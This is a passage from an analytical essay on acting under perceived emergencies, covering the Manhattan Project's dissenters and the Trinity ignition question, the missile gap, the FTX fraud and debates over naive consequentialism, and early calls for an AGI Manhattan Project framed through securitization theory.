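Belfield and Ruhl think the American scientists were "surely right" to press for the project that year, given how little they knew. This seems correct. Even someone who gave Germany only a 10% chance of getting the bomb first had a strong reason to start building one, because Hitler might have used a monopoly to win the war. But a person who acts on a guess about a rival also has a reason to keep checking it, and to decide in advance what to do if it is wrong.

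### What the Alsos mission found

In 1943 the American army created the Alsos mission, a group of scientists and soldiers who followed the Allied armies through Europe to check on German nuclear research. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, wrote that papers found in Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American bomb test, were "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in work on reactors.

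The discovery at Strasbourg did not stop the project, and many of the people whose fear of Germany had started the work apparently never heard about the discovery. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe, six months after Strasbourg. Secrecy had kept the evidence from them, so they could not reconsider their belief.

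### Why nearly everyone stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project to prevent a Nazi victory and worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", that he felt this betrayed an ally whose soldiers were dying in their thousands every day.

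When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave the Manhattan Project. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books by a writer who had spoken to him, he heard the news from James Chadwick, a senior British physicist, and was, as far as the writer knew, the only scientist to resign over it.

Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed, both before he announced his decision to leave and long afterwards. The most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to work on controlling it once there was peace. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people a minority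 with a conscience. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used.

This is one man's recollection after forty years, and he had reasons to judge harshly those who made the other choice. But the dates show that waiting left little time for debate. Those who postponed it out of curiosity had three weeks between the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 and the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Those who waited for peace could not affect the bomb's use in that war.

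The argument about Japan was serious, since an invasion might have killed enormous numbers of people on both sides, but it was a new argument. Japan had no atomic bomb and was losing, so the war against it could not meet Walzer's condition of an imminent and exceptional danger to the community breaking the rules. Anyone who had joined the project because of Hitler needed to judge the new purpose separately, and the project's momentum made it easy to continue without doing so.

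Leaving was also difficult. Security officers showed Chadwick a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily refuted it using the dates the agents had included, but the officers still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues never learned that he had resigned because of facts they also knew.

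Decades later he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation, because people seem to abandon morality once fighting starts.

### The Franck Report

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, open disagreement came mainly from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where a seven-member committee under the physicist James Franck considered how to reveal the bomb to the world. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust the United States needed for an international ban on nuclear weapons.

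They also addressed readers who thought such a ban impossible. If a nuclear arms race was inevitable, they argued, using the bomb early would only start it sooner, and the United States would do better to extend its lead first. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

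This was prudent consequentialism. Franck and colleagues gave weight to lost trust and a bad precedent, which are slow effects that people focused on the next few months of a war could easily overlook.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts how Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide told him, falsely, that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was away. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note objecting that the report left out the lives the bomb would probably save and the warning its use would give the world. The Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb against Japan without warning. Eugene Rabinowitch, the report's main drafter, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

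Its proposal received an indirect reply on 16 June, when Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote in *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They admitted that other scientists disagreed, and they wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it. They also said they had no special competence in political or military problems, although their main recommendation was about one.

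### Szilard's petition

Szilard had helped start the project and now tried to limit the use of the bomb. On 17 July, the day after the Trinity test, he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They said that the danger of an atomic attack on America had justified the work, but that Germany's defeat had "averted" this danger. They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

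Szilard (1945) explained in *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, a covering letter for an earlier draft, that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He thought there were arguments from expediency on both sides and that they needed a longer analysis. The Chicago dissenters had thus made two kinds of case within about a month, with Franck's committee arguing mainly from results and Szilard asking for restraint as a duty.

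Truman never saw Szilard's petition. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Groves insisted that it go through official channels. It went from Szilard to Compton, then to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret. Truman might well have rejected it anyway, but the officials who controlled whether it reached him opposed what it said.

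Project leaders had other ways to limit dissent. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced uranium for the bomb, officers stopped people circulating the petition because it implied that a usable weapon existed. Many workers could not have signed because they did not know what they were making. At Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded Edward Teller not to collect signatures by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Only weeks earlier, Oppenheimer had signed the panel's advice to use the bomb. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving in.

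After the war Groves looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilard, but he found none. Few of the signers continued in weapons work. Some could not get security clearance, and others still objected to the work.

### What the Chicago scientists wanted

Compton also asked for a poll. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes from a secret ballot at the laboratory in July:

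| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
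| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could find support in these figures. About 83% chose some kind of demonstration before, or instead of, full use, while 87% chose an option that allowed full use in the end. The most popular option was also the vaguest, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean anything from a blast over an empty bay to an attack on a naval base. About two-thirds of the eligible academic staff voted, and the poll did not cover the project's other sites. Still, most of those who voted wanted to give Japan a chance to surrender after a demonstration, and Japan did not get one.

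Historians still dispute whether the bomb shortened the war. Between 6 and 9 August 1945, the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, and it is hard to separate the effect of the bombings on its government from that of the Soviet declaration. If the bombs brought peace sooner, they probably saved many lives, including in the Asian countries still occupied by Japan. That would be a substantial defence of using them, but it would not show that a demonstration of the bomb would have failed.

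### Could the test have ended the world?

Some of the project's scientists had also considered a danger greater than anything Germany threatened. In 1942 Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the possibility seriously enough to travel to see Compton about it.

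Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, quickly calculated that an atomic bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. In a 1991 interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said the physicists had settled the matter before the test. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) agrees that Bethe's estimates were reassuring, but points out that the scientists could not call ignition impossible because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

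Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the theory in a classified report in 1946, a year after Trinity. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy that would escape as radiation, and found that the losses were always greater, so the reaction would die out. But they wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental evidence made further work "highly desirable". Experiments in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses even less readily than they had assumed.

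So the danger was never real, and the question is how sure anyone could have been of that in July 1945. Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had approved the test after putting the odds at slightly less than one in three million. Bethe said Buck had misunderstood him and that there was no chance at all. At those odds, with roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, the expected number of deaths was under 800, fewer than the war killed on an average day. But the calculation itself could have been wrong. If there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake in the physics, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignition given that mistake, this would add a risk of one in a million, about three times Compton's figure.

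Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. But Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the test, so a delay for more experiments would have meant a longer war with Japan, which would have done serious harm but could not have led to Nazi rule. A few people accepted whatever small risk remained on behalf of everyone else.

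In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) treats Trinity as a precedent for AI companies that release models without being able to rule out catastrophe. He compares the call for more research at the end of the 1946 report with a similar one in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. His account implies that the physicists wrote their report before the test, which makes them look more reckless than they were. He also leaves out that Bethe could use well-understood physics to put an upper limit on the danger. Nobody has an equivalent theory of what an advanced AI system will do, so the AI case may be more worrying.

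### The missile gap

In 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American experts came to believe that the United States was losing another race. They feared that a "missile gap" would let the Soviets blackmail the country or destroy its forces in a surprise attack.

In 1960, the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, while the Air Force predicted 200 and the Army and Navy 50, according to a May 1961 CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). That September, a new national intelligence estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), reported a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers.

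Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, put the true number lower still. He said the Soviets had four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. Belfield and Ruhl quote him as attributing the figure of four to the September estimate, which actually gave the higher range. The Air Force forecast was at least eight times too high on the official count and fifty times too high on Ellsberg's.

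The Air Force was also going to operate America's ICBMs, so it stood to gain from a large Soviet force. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and had the opposite incentive. Their forecast was the most accurate, but Belfield and Ruhl say that policymakers sidelined them. A forecaster with a stake in the answer may still be right, but that stake is a good reason to ask for evidence from someone without one.

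The Soviet threat was real. The same September estimate confirmed earlier figures for medium-range missiles, which could reach America's allies in Europe. The mistake was about how many ICBMs the Soviets had and how soon they would have more, which was the part of the claim that made it an emergency. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the American rush to build ICBMs was unnecessary for deterring a Soviet first strike, and that it hastened a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The correction did not reverse the build-up, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs.

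## FTX and the debate over naive consequentialism

Sam Bankman-Fried ran a private company in peacetime, unlike the people who built the atomic bomb for governments at war. He told the public he was getting rich in order to give the money away. The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, had suggested this plan, known as "earning to give", when Bankman-Fried was a physics student at MIT. A decade later his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed, and the public learned that he had been spending his customers' deposits. People in the movement then had to ask whether its ideas had encouraged him. Many of them also worried about AI, which gave them a second reason to ask, because someone who would steal to buy malaria nets might do much worse to prevent human extinction.

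### The fraud and the sentence

Customers deposited money with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, to trade digital currencies, and he promised them that their funds would be secure. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), he moved their money freely to Alameda Research, a hedge fund he controlled, and spent it on things the customers had not authorised, some for his own benefit.

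Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated Bankman-Fried on and off, was the main witness to how this worked. The Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts* summarises her evidence that Alameda obtained about $14 billion of customer assets and later repaid some of it. Customers sent deposits to accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda had special access at FTX. It used the assets for trading, investments, political donations, loans to insiders and repayments to its lenders.

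In mid-2022 cryptocurrency prices fell and Alameda's lenders began asking for their money back. Ellison calculated that Alameda could not repay them without using customers' funds. She drew up several versions of its balance sheet and later testified that Bankman-Fried picked one that hid roughly $10 billion borrowed from customers. In November the news site CoinDesk published a leaked Alameda balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them all and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

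A jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions and the sentence on 12 June 2026, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive.

On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually have got their money back. In *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, White notes that some of the investments, particularly a stake in the AI company Anthropic, did very well after the collapse and substantially helped to repay customers. The judges considered this irrelevant, ruling that customers "were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money", however strongly he believed he could return it. They relied on a 2025 Supreme Court decision that a person who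 lies to get someone's money commits fraud even without meaning to cause a loss.

The repayment was also less complete than it sounds, because the bankruptcy plan valued each customer's holdings at their dollar price in November 2022. Cryptocurrencies were cheap then, so a customer who had held bitcoin missed most of its later rise. Kaplan said at the sentencing that a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas and wins does not deserve a shorter sentence for paying it back.

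Bankman-Fried has few options left. Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026 (Bloomberg, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge*, 2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction and the $11 billion forfeiture order, which he calls a "crushing fine" (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*). That petition was still pending in late October, with the government's response due on 16 November (YesPress, *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed*, 2026). He has also applied for a presidential pardon, but White points out that it is the kind that takes effect after a sentence ends. It would restore rights such as voting but would not release him from prison.

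### What he said about lying and stealing

Ellison told the jury on 11 October 2023 that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, roughly a consequentialist who measures results by everyone's well-being. She said he thought rules such as "don't lie" or "don't steal" had no place in that framework, Weiss (2023) reports in *Caroline Ellison’s latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*.

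InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie’* gives a fuller version of her answer, in which Ellison said Bankman-Fried believed that the ways people try to justify the rules under utilitarianism "didn't work". If she remembered this correctly, he knew the prudent consequentialist's case for firm rules and had rejected it. That fits what he wrote on the utilitarian discussion site Felicifia about a decade before FTX collapsed, when he argued that stealing was not wrong in principle.

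Ellison also testified that years of this made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal" (Katersky 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says*). When she joined Alameda, she said, she would not have believed that she would one day send lenders false balance sheets or take customers' money. She had pleaded guilty and was testifying under a cooperation agreement, so she had a reason to present herself as someone Bankman-Fried had led astray. But she was under oath and describing her own conduct, and hers is at least a plausible account of how a moral theory can weaken a person's scruples when a boss keeps repeating it.

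### Double or nothing with the Earth

Bankman-Fried had also discussed risk in a March 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*. Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the second Earth really doubled the total value. His concern was that people might have colonised that other planet anyway. Cowen then asked whether playing repeatedly would end in nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

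His answer follows from maximising expected value. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so each round looks 2% better than stopping. The chance that anything is left shrinks at the same time:

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Number of Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
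| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by 22%, but there is a 99.88% chance that everyone is gone. Another round always raises the expected value, so a player who maximizes it every time never stops and is certain to end up with nothing, which is worse than not playing at all.

Investors usually avoid this trap by staking only part of what they have. The well-known Kelly criterion sets the stake that maximises the long-run growth rate of a bettor's money. For a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 2% of that money. Ten rounds raise the expected total by only about 0.4%, but the bettor is almost sure to stay solvent. In December 2020, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that he would bet far more than the Kelly stake, because his money was for charity and each extra dollar was worth nearly as much to him as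 the last.

He was partly right. A second million dollars changes one person's life less than the first did, but it may pay for nearly as many malaria nets. A donor whose gifts are a small part of all charity can therefore reasonably take bigger risks than a family saving for retirement. The argument is weaker for a donor with several billion dollars, who runs out of the best projects to fund.

The bigger mistake was to treat zero as the worst possible result. In Cowen's game the loser ends up with nothing, but someone who bets other people's money can end up far below that. Suppose that losing also harms other people by a fraction c of the stake. One round is then worth 1.02 − 0.49c times the stake, so the bet is a bad one whenever c is more than about 0.04, even for somebody who doesn't mind risk. When FTX failed, customers lost access to their savings, charities lost grants they had planned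 around, and the movement lost much of its reputation.

Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried had applied the same thinking to the whole world, saying he would flip a coin that would destroy the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. Kaplan brought this up at the sentencing. Other people would have no say in that bet, and FTX's customers did not even know their money was being risked.

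### Had the movement always opposed this?

MacAskill responded on Twitter on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. He wrote that effective altruists had emphasised honesty, integrity and common-sense moral constraints for years, and that Bankman-Fried had not listened if he had misused customers' money. He quoted his own book, *What We Owe the Future*, published that summer, which warned that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are "in practice, almost never correct".

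Critics responded by citing an article that MacAskill had written with Benjamin Todd for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation the two had founded. Todd and MacAskill advised that in the vast majority of cases people should not take a harmful job in order to do more good, but they allowed rare exceptions. To the critics, the exceptions showed that the movement did believe ends could justify means, if only rarely.

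Both sides were partly right. Nobody could honestly read the article as permission for fraud, and a job that does some harm is very different from theft. But "almost never" and "the vast majority" are claims about how often exceptions are correct. They let a confident person reply that this is one of the rare cases, as people about to make a mistake tend to think, whereas a constraint would not. Still, the book also said that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it brings about the best outcome, so MacAskill had not relied on results alone.

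Two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the essay "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous". He argued that anyone who tries to get as much as possible of one thing will by default sacrifice everything else, including things whose importance they have not noticed. He added that effective altruists do not really know what they are trying to maximise, since they disagree about how to value animals, future people and much else. He thought the movement mostly worked well because its members were moderate people who didn't follow its central idea all the way. He wanted them to keep adding moderation deliberately, and he expected that to be a constant struggle. Relying on people not to take a philosophy too literally is an odd way to defend it, but his description of the movement was probably accurate.

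Soon after FTX collapsed, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defended utilitarianism, arguing that critics had confused it with its naive form. A prudent utilitarian knows that people who talk themselves into fraud for the greater good have a dreadful record, and so treats the conclusion "I should commit fraud" as a sign of a mistake in the reasoning.

Other members of the movement listed what someone considering stealing for charity should take into account. The authorities may catch the thief and take back the money before it helps anyone. The thief loses the reputation needed to do good later, and the scandal hurts everyone who works for the same cause. The original estimate may be wrong. All of this happened at FTX. One of them also pointed out that the crudest form of naive consequentialism, which counts only immediate effects, cannot justify stealing to give, because the donation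 comes after the theft.

This is a good case against what Bankman-Fried did. It is a weaker reason to trust consequentialists in general, because their commitment to honesty still depends on whether honesty has good results. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted an awkward consequence of this view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), writing that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. A person who believes this will praise honesty in public whether or not they intend to be honest, so outsiders cannot tell their intentions from what they say. A movement whose members judge actions mostly by their results therefore needs ordinary safeguards such as audits, independent boards and people who are allowed to say no.

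### Risky beneficentrism

In 2023, some members traced FTX to a mix of attitudes they called "risky beneficentrism". Chappell had coined "beneficentrism" for the modest view that helping others is an important part of life. Risky beneficentrism adds a large appetite for risk, sensitivity to the number of people an act affects, willingness to act alone, a belief that breaking social norms is permissible, and neglect of indirect effects.

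Most of these traits are harmless or even admirable separately. Somebody who cares whether an act helps ten people or ten thousand is usually a better donor, and people who broke the norms of their day helped end slavery. The traits cause trouble when they combine. Sensitivity to numbers makes the possible benefit look enormous, the appetite for risk makes a small chance of achieving it look acceptable, and acting alone leaves out the people who might object.

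Lax governance, headquarters in the Bahamas and a business close to gambling would have worried many outsiders, but to people who shared his values, Bankman-Fried looked like an unconventional altruist taking bold risks. The same members warned that moving everyone from effective altruism into a new AI safety movement would not solve this problem, because people who believe AI could cause human extinction can justify the same risks just as easily. They said attempts to harm AI researchers might become more likely.

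It is hard to know how much consequentialist ideas contributed to the fraud, though. It also required a dishonest man with almost no supervision, and such people exist in every industry. Professional investors, most of whom had no interest in moral philosophy, had put nearly two billion dollars into FTX without noticing the problem.

### Yudkowsky's argument from human error

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who is among the most pessimistic about its dangers, had already made a consequentialist case for firm rules in "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", published in October 2008. He began with the observation that power corrupts. A young revolutionary sincerely believes that he will rule better than the old elite, takes power, and behaves much as they did. Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary explanation, in which people whose ancestors gained from seizing power would tend to inherit a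 sincere feeling that they ought to seize it for everybody's good. They experience this feeling as a moral insight, so they cannot find the error by checking whether they mean well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described humans as running on "corrupted hardware". If a person's judgement fails in a predictable direction, they may do better by following a rule such as not cheating to gain power, even when cheating seems to benefit everyone. The rule is still justified by results, but by what happens when humans are allowed to make exceptions rather than by what one act is expected to achieve.

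Yudkowsky applied this to the philosopher's case of killing one innocent person to save five. He agreed that the killing might be right for a being that knew all the facts for certain and was not prone to self-serving error, but he refused to draw the same conclusion for himself because a human can never have the certainty that the example assumes.

Some invented numbers show how strong the argument can be. Suppose people face 1,000 occasions on which they might break a rule, and breaking it would truly be best on only 10. They are good judges, so they recognise 90% of the real exceptions and wrongly see an exception in only 5% of the other cases:

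- Real exceptions they recognise: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- False exceptions: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5
- Share of perceived exceptions that are real: 9 / (9 + 49.5), or about 15%

Even someone who is right about 95% of ordinary cases will be wrong about 85% of the time when they feel sure that a case is special. Real exceptions are so rare that ordinary cases mistaken for exceptions outnumber them, even when the error rate is small. If self-interest raises that error rate from 5% to 20%, only about 4% of the perceived exceptions are real.

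### When the stakes have no limit

The 15% figure isn't enough to decide whether to break the rule, because the sizes of the benefit and harm also matter. If breaking the rule brings a benefit B when the exception is real and a harm H when it is false, people who act on their judgement over the 1,000 occasions gain 9B and lose 49.5H. They do better to keep the rule unless B is more than 5.5 times H.

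For everyday lies and thefts, B will rarely be that much bigger than H. But suppose a real exception would prevent human extinction, while a false one would only cheat some investors. B is then millions of times H, and a 15% chance of being right is more than enough. The argument from human error therefore fails in the kind of case that worries people who think about AI, and it fails even more easily for anyone who accepts the astronomical value of future lives.

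One reply is that a mistaken fraud can also raise the risk of extinction, so the harm H grows with the benefit B. If a false exception does a quarter as much harm as a real one does good, the gains are 9B and the losses about 12.4B. Keeping the rule is then better whether B is a thousand lives or a trillion.

People may also judge less well when the stakes are higher. They tell small lies often enough to learn which ones go wrong, but nobody has practice at preventing human extinction. If real exceptions are ten times rarer, at 1 in 1,000, the benefit has to be about 55 times the harm to justify breaking the rule. High enough stakes could still justify it unless the chance of being right falls at least as fast as the stakes rise. There is no general reason to expect that a danger a million times bigger makes someone a million times less likely to be right about it.

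A consequentialist who wants the rule to hold at any stakes needs a further argument. Yudkowsky proposed one a few days after the first essay. "Ethical Injunctions" argues for some prohibitions that a person should not break even after thinking of a seemingly good reason to do so. The calculation that favours an exception comes from the same faulty judgement that the rule guards against, so redoing it with larger numbers doesn't make it more trustworthy. The person will also refuse on the few occasions when breaking the rule would have been best. Somebody who adopts this policy behaves much like a believer in moral constraints, and faces the same difficulty with extreme cases as threshold deontologists.

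A less drastic answer is to ask someone else. Suppose a second person has the same error rates and judges independently, and nobody acts unless both agree. They will agree to act on 8.1 of the 10 real exceptions (0.9 × 0.9 × 10) and about 2.5 of the 990 false ones (0.05 × 0.05 × 990). About 77% of the exceptions they act on will be real, compared with 15% when one person decides alone.

But consulting a second person helps only if that person is independent. Ellison might have been that person at Alameda, but by her own account she had gradually adopted Bankman-Fried's views. An adviser who shares the boss's theory, works for his company and hears his arguments every day will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Secrecy then stops anyone else from checking. Someone committing fraud has to hide it from the customers, and so can't use the easiest protection against error, which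 is to ask the people affected what they think.

### Did belief in near AI contribute?

Bankman-Fried spent heavily on AI. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It listed AI first among its interests, ahead of biological threats. That spring, Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI and said they would put safety first.

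This suggests that AI mattered to him, but there is little sign that he thought the danger was imminent. In September 2022, Future Fund staff offered prizes to anyone who could change their minds about AI, and published their own estimates for people to dispute. They gave a 20% chance that AGI would arrive by 2043 and a 15% chance that, if it arrived, loss of control would lead to an existential catastrophe. These estimates are frightening, but they don't imply that the danger was a year or two away, so anyone who held them had time to make money honestly.

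The order of events also counts against AI as the main cause. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, testified that in 2019, almost three years before the Future Fund existed, programmers gave Alameda the power to overdraw its FTX account. Ellison's list of where the money went includes trading losses, political donations and loans to insiders. When Bankman-Fried chose the false balance sheet in 2022, the pressing danger was that his lenders would find out how little Alameda had. He could have told them the truth instead. That would probably have ended his companies, but it would have left fewer customers exposed.

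Sam Bankman-Fried's motives are hard to establish even apart from AI. His defence was that he had acted in good faith while two real businesses failed, so nobody tested an "ends justify means" defence at the trial. A few days after the bankruptcy, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in private messages whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front. He replied that a lot of it was, though "not all of it." He later said he had been referring to shallow corporate good works. If he was telling Piper the truth, his philosophy was partly advertising for a fairly ordinary fraud.

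Bankman-Fried may also have sincerely believed at 20 that he should steal to save the world, and found the same belief a convenient excuse at 30. Motivated reasoning can be both sincere and self-interested, and a man who wants to be rich and good has a strong incentive to adopt a theory in which getting rich is a means of doing good. FTX is therefore better evidence about how people excuse their own conduct than about how expecting transformative AI soon affects them. It shows that, even without an emergency, a person can talk calmly about betting the world, run a company the same way and be widely admired for it.

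### Trust and reform afterwards

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before the bankruptcy, saying they could no longer honour many of their grants. In the following months, the research group Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs much of the movement's community work, surveyed members about the crisis. Most respondents seem to have blamed the people in charge more than the philosophy. Just over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. More than half said the crisis had given them concerns about its central organisations, but only about a quarter said the same about its principles.

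The survey probably understates the damage, because people who had left in disgust were less likely to answer it. Rethink Priorities' researchers acknowledged this, though they saw little sign of a mass departure. They also found only small effects among the general public and American students. A later collection of figures on how the movement was doing showed a clear and sizable decline after the collapse. Both findings could be true, since most of the public had never heard of effective altruism and had no opinion of it to revise.

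People had good reason to be angry with the movement's leaders. In March 2023 TIME reported that several of them had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried years earlier, after a group of senior staff left Alameda in 2018 over how he ran it. The warnings were about his honesty and his carelessness with money, not the later fraud. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. Even so, the people best placed to investigate the complaints had a conflict of interest, because their organisations stood to receive his money.

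Effective Ventures agreed in December 2023 to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. MacAskill left its British board in 2023. Effective Ventures also decided to split up, and by 2025 both the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours were independent organisations with their own boards. The split makes it less likely that one donor's disgrace will bring down all the organisations at once, and it gives more people the standing to object.

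The movement did less about the reasoning. Members had proposed screening out manipulative people, trusting a colleague's warning more when a project looked risky, and making the movement more professional and less like a circle of friends. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far these habits have spread. Meanwhile, the movement has shifted further towards AI. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, which it thought might happen by 2030. Its advisers now speak every day to people who believe that the stakes are enormous and, unlike the Future Fund's staff in 2022, that very little time is left.

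## Calls for a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence

In his long June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028. Five months later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. These proposals were public, whereas FTX's customers never heard about the risks Bankman-Fried was taking with their money. Supporters of the proposals had to persuade other people before anything could happen, so much depended on how they described the danger.

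### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Political scientists use the word securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they kept the traditional link between security and survival but asked how people come to see an issue as a matter of life and death. The issue might be environmental, economic, social or political as well as military.

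In their account, a speaker with some authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something the audience values, usually a nation, and proposes an exceptional measure as the way out. This securitizes the issue only if the audience agrees. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the book's comparison with placing a bet, making a promise or naming a ship, each of which a person does by saying the words.

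*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay posted on the EA Forum in 2024, gives the example of a hypothetical coal plant near a border whose air pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Almost nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. But if the country with the plant fired a missile across the border and killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a serious option, even though fewer people had died.

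Securitization theory is useful because it directs attention to who is declaring a threat, whom they have to convince, and which normal procedure they want to set aside. It does not imply that the threat is imaginary. Governments securitized Covid in 2020, when the virus was killing people. The theory also can't settle whether a measure is wise.

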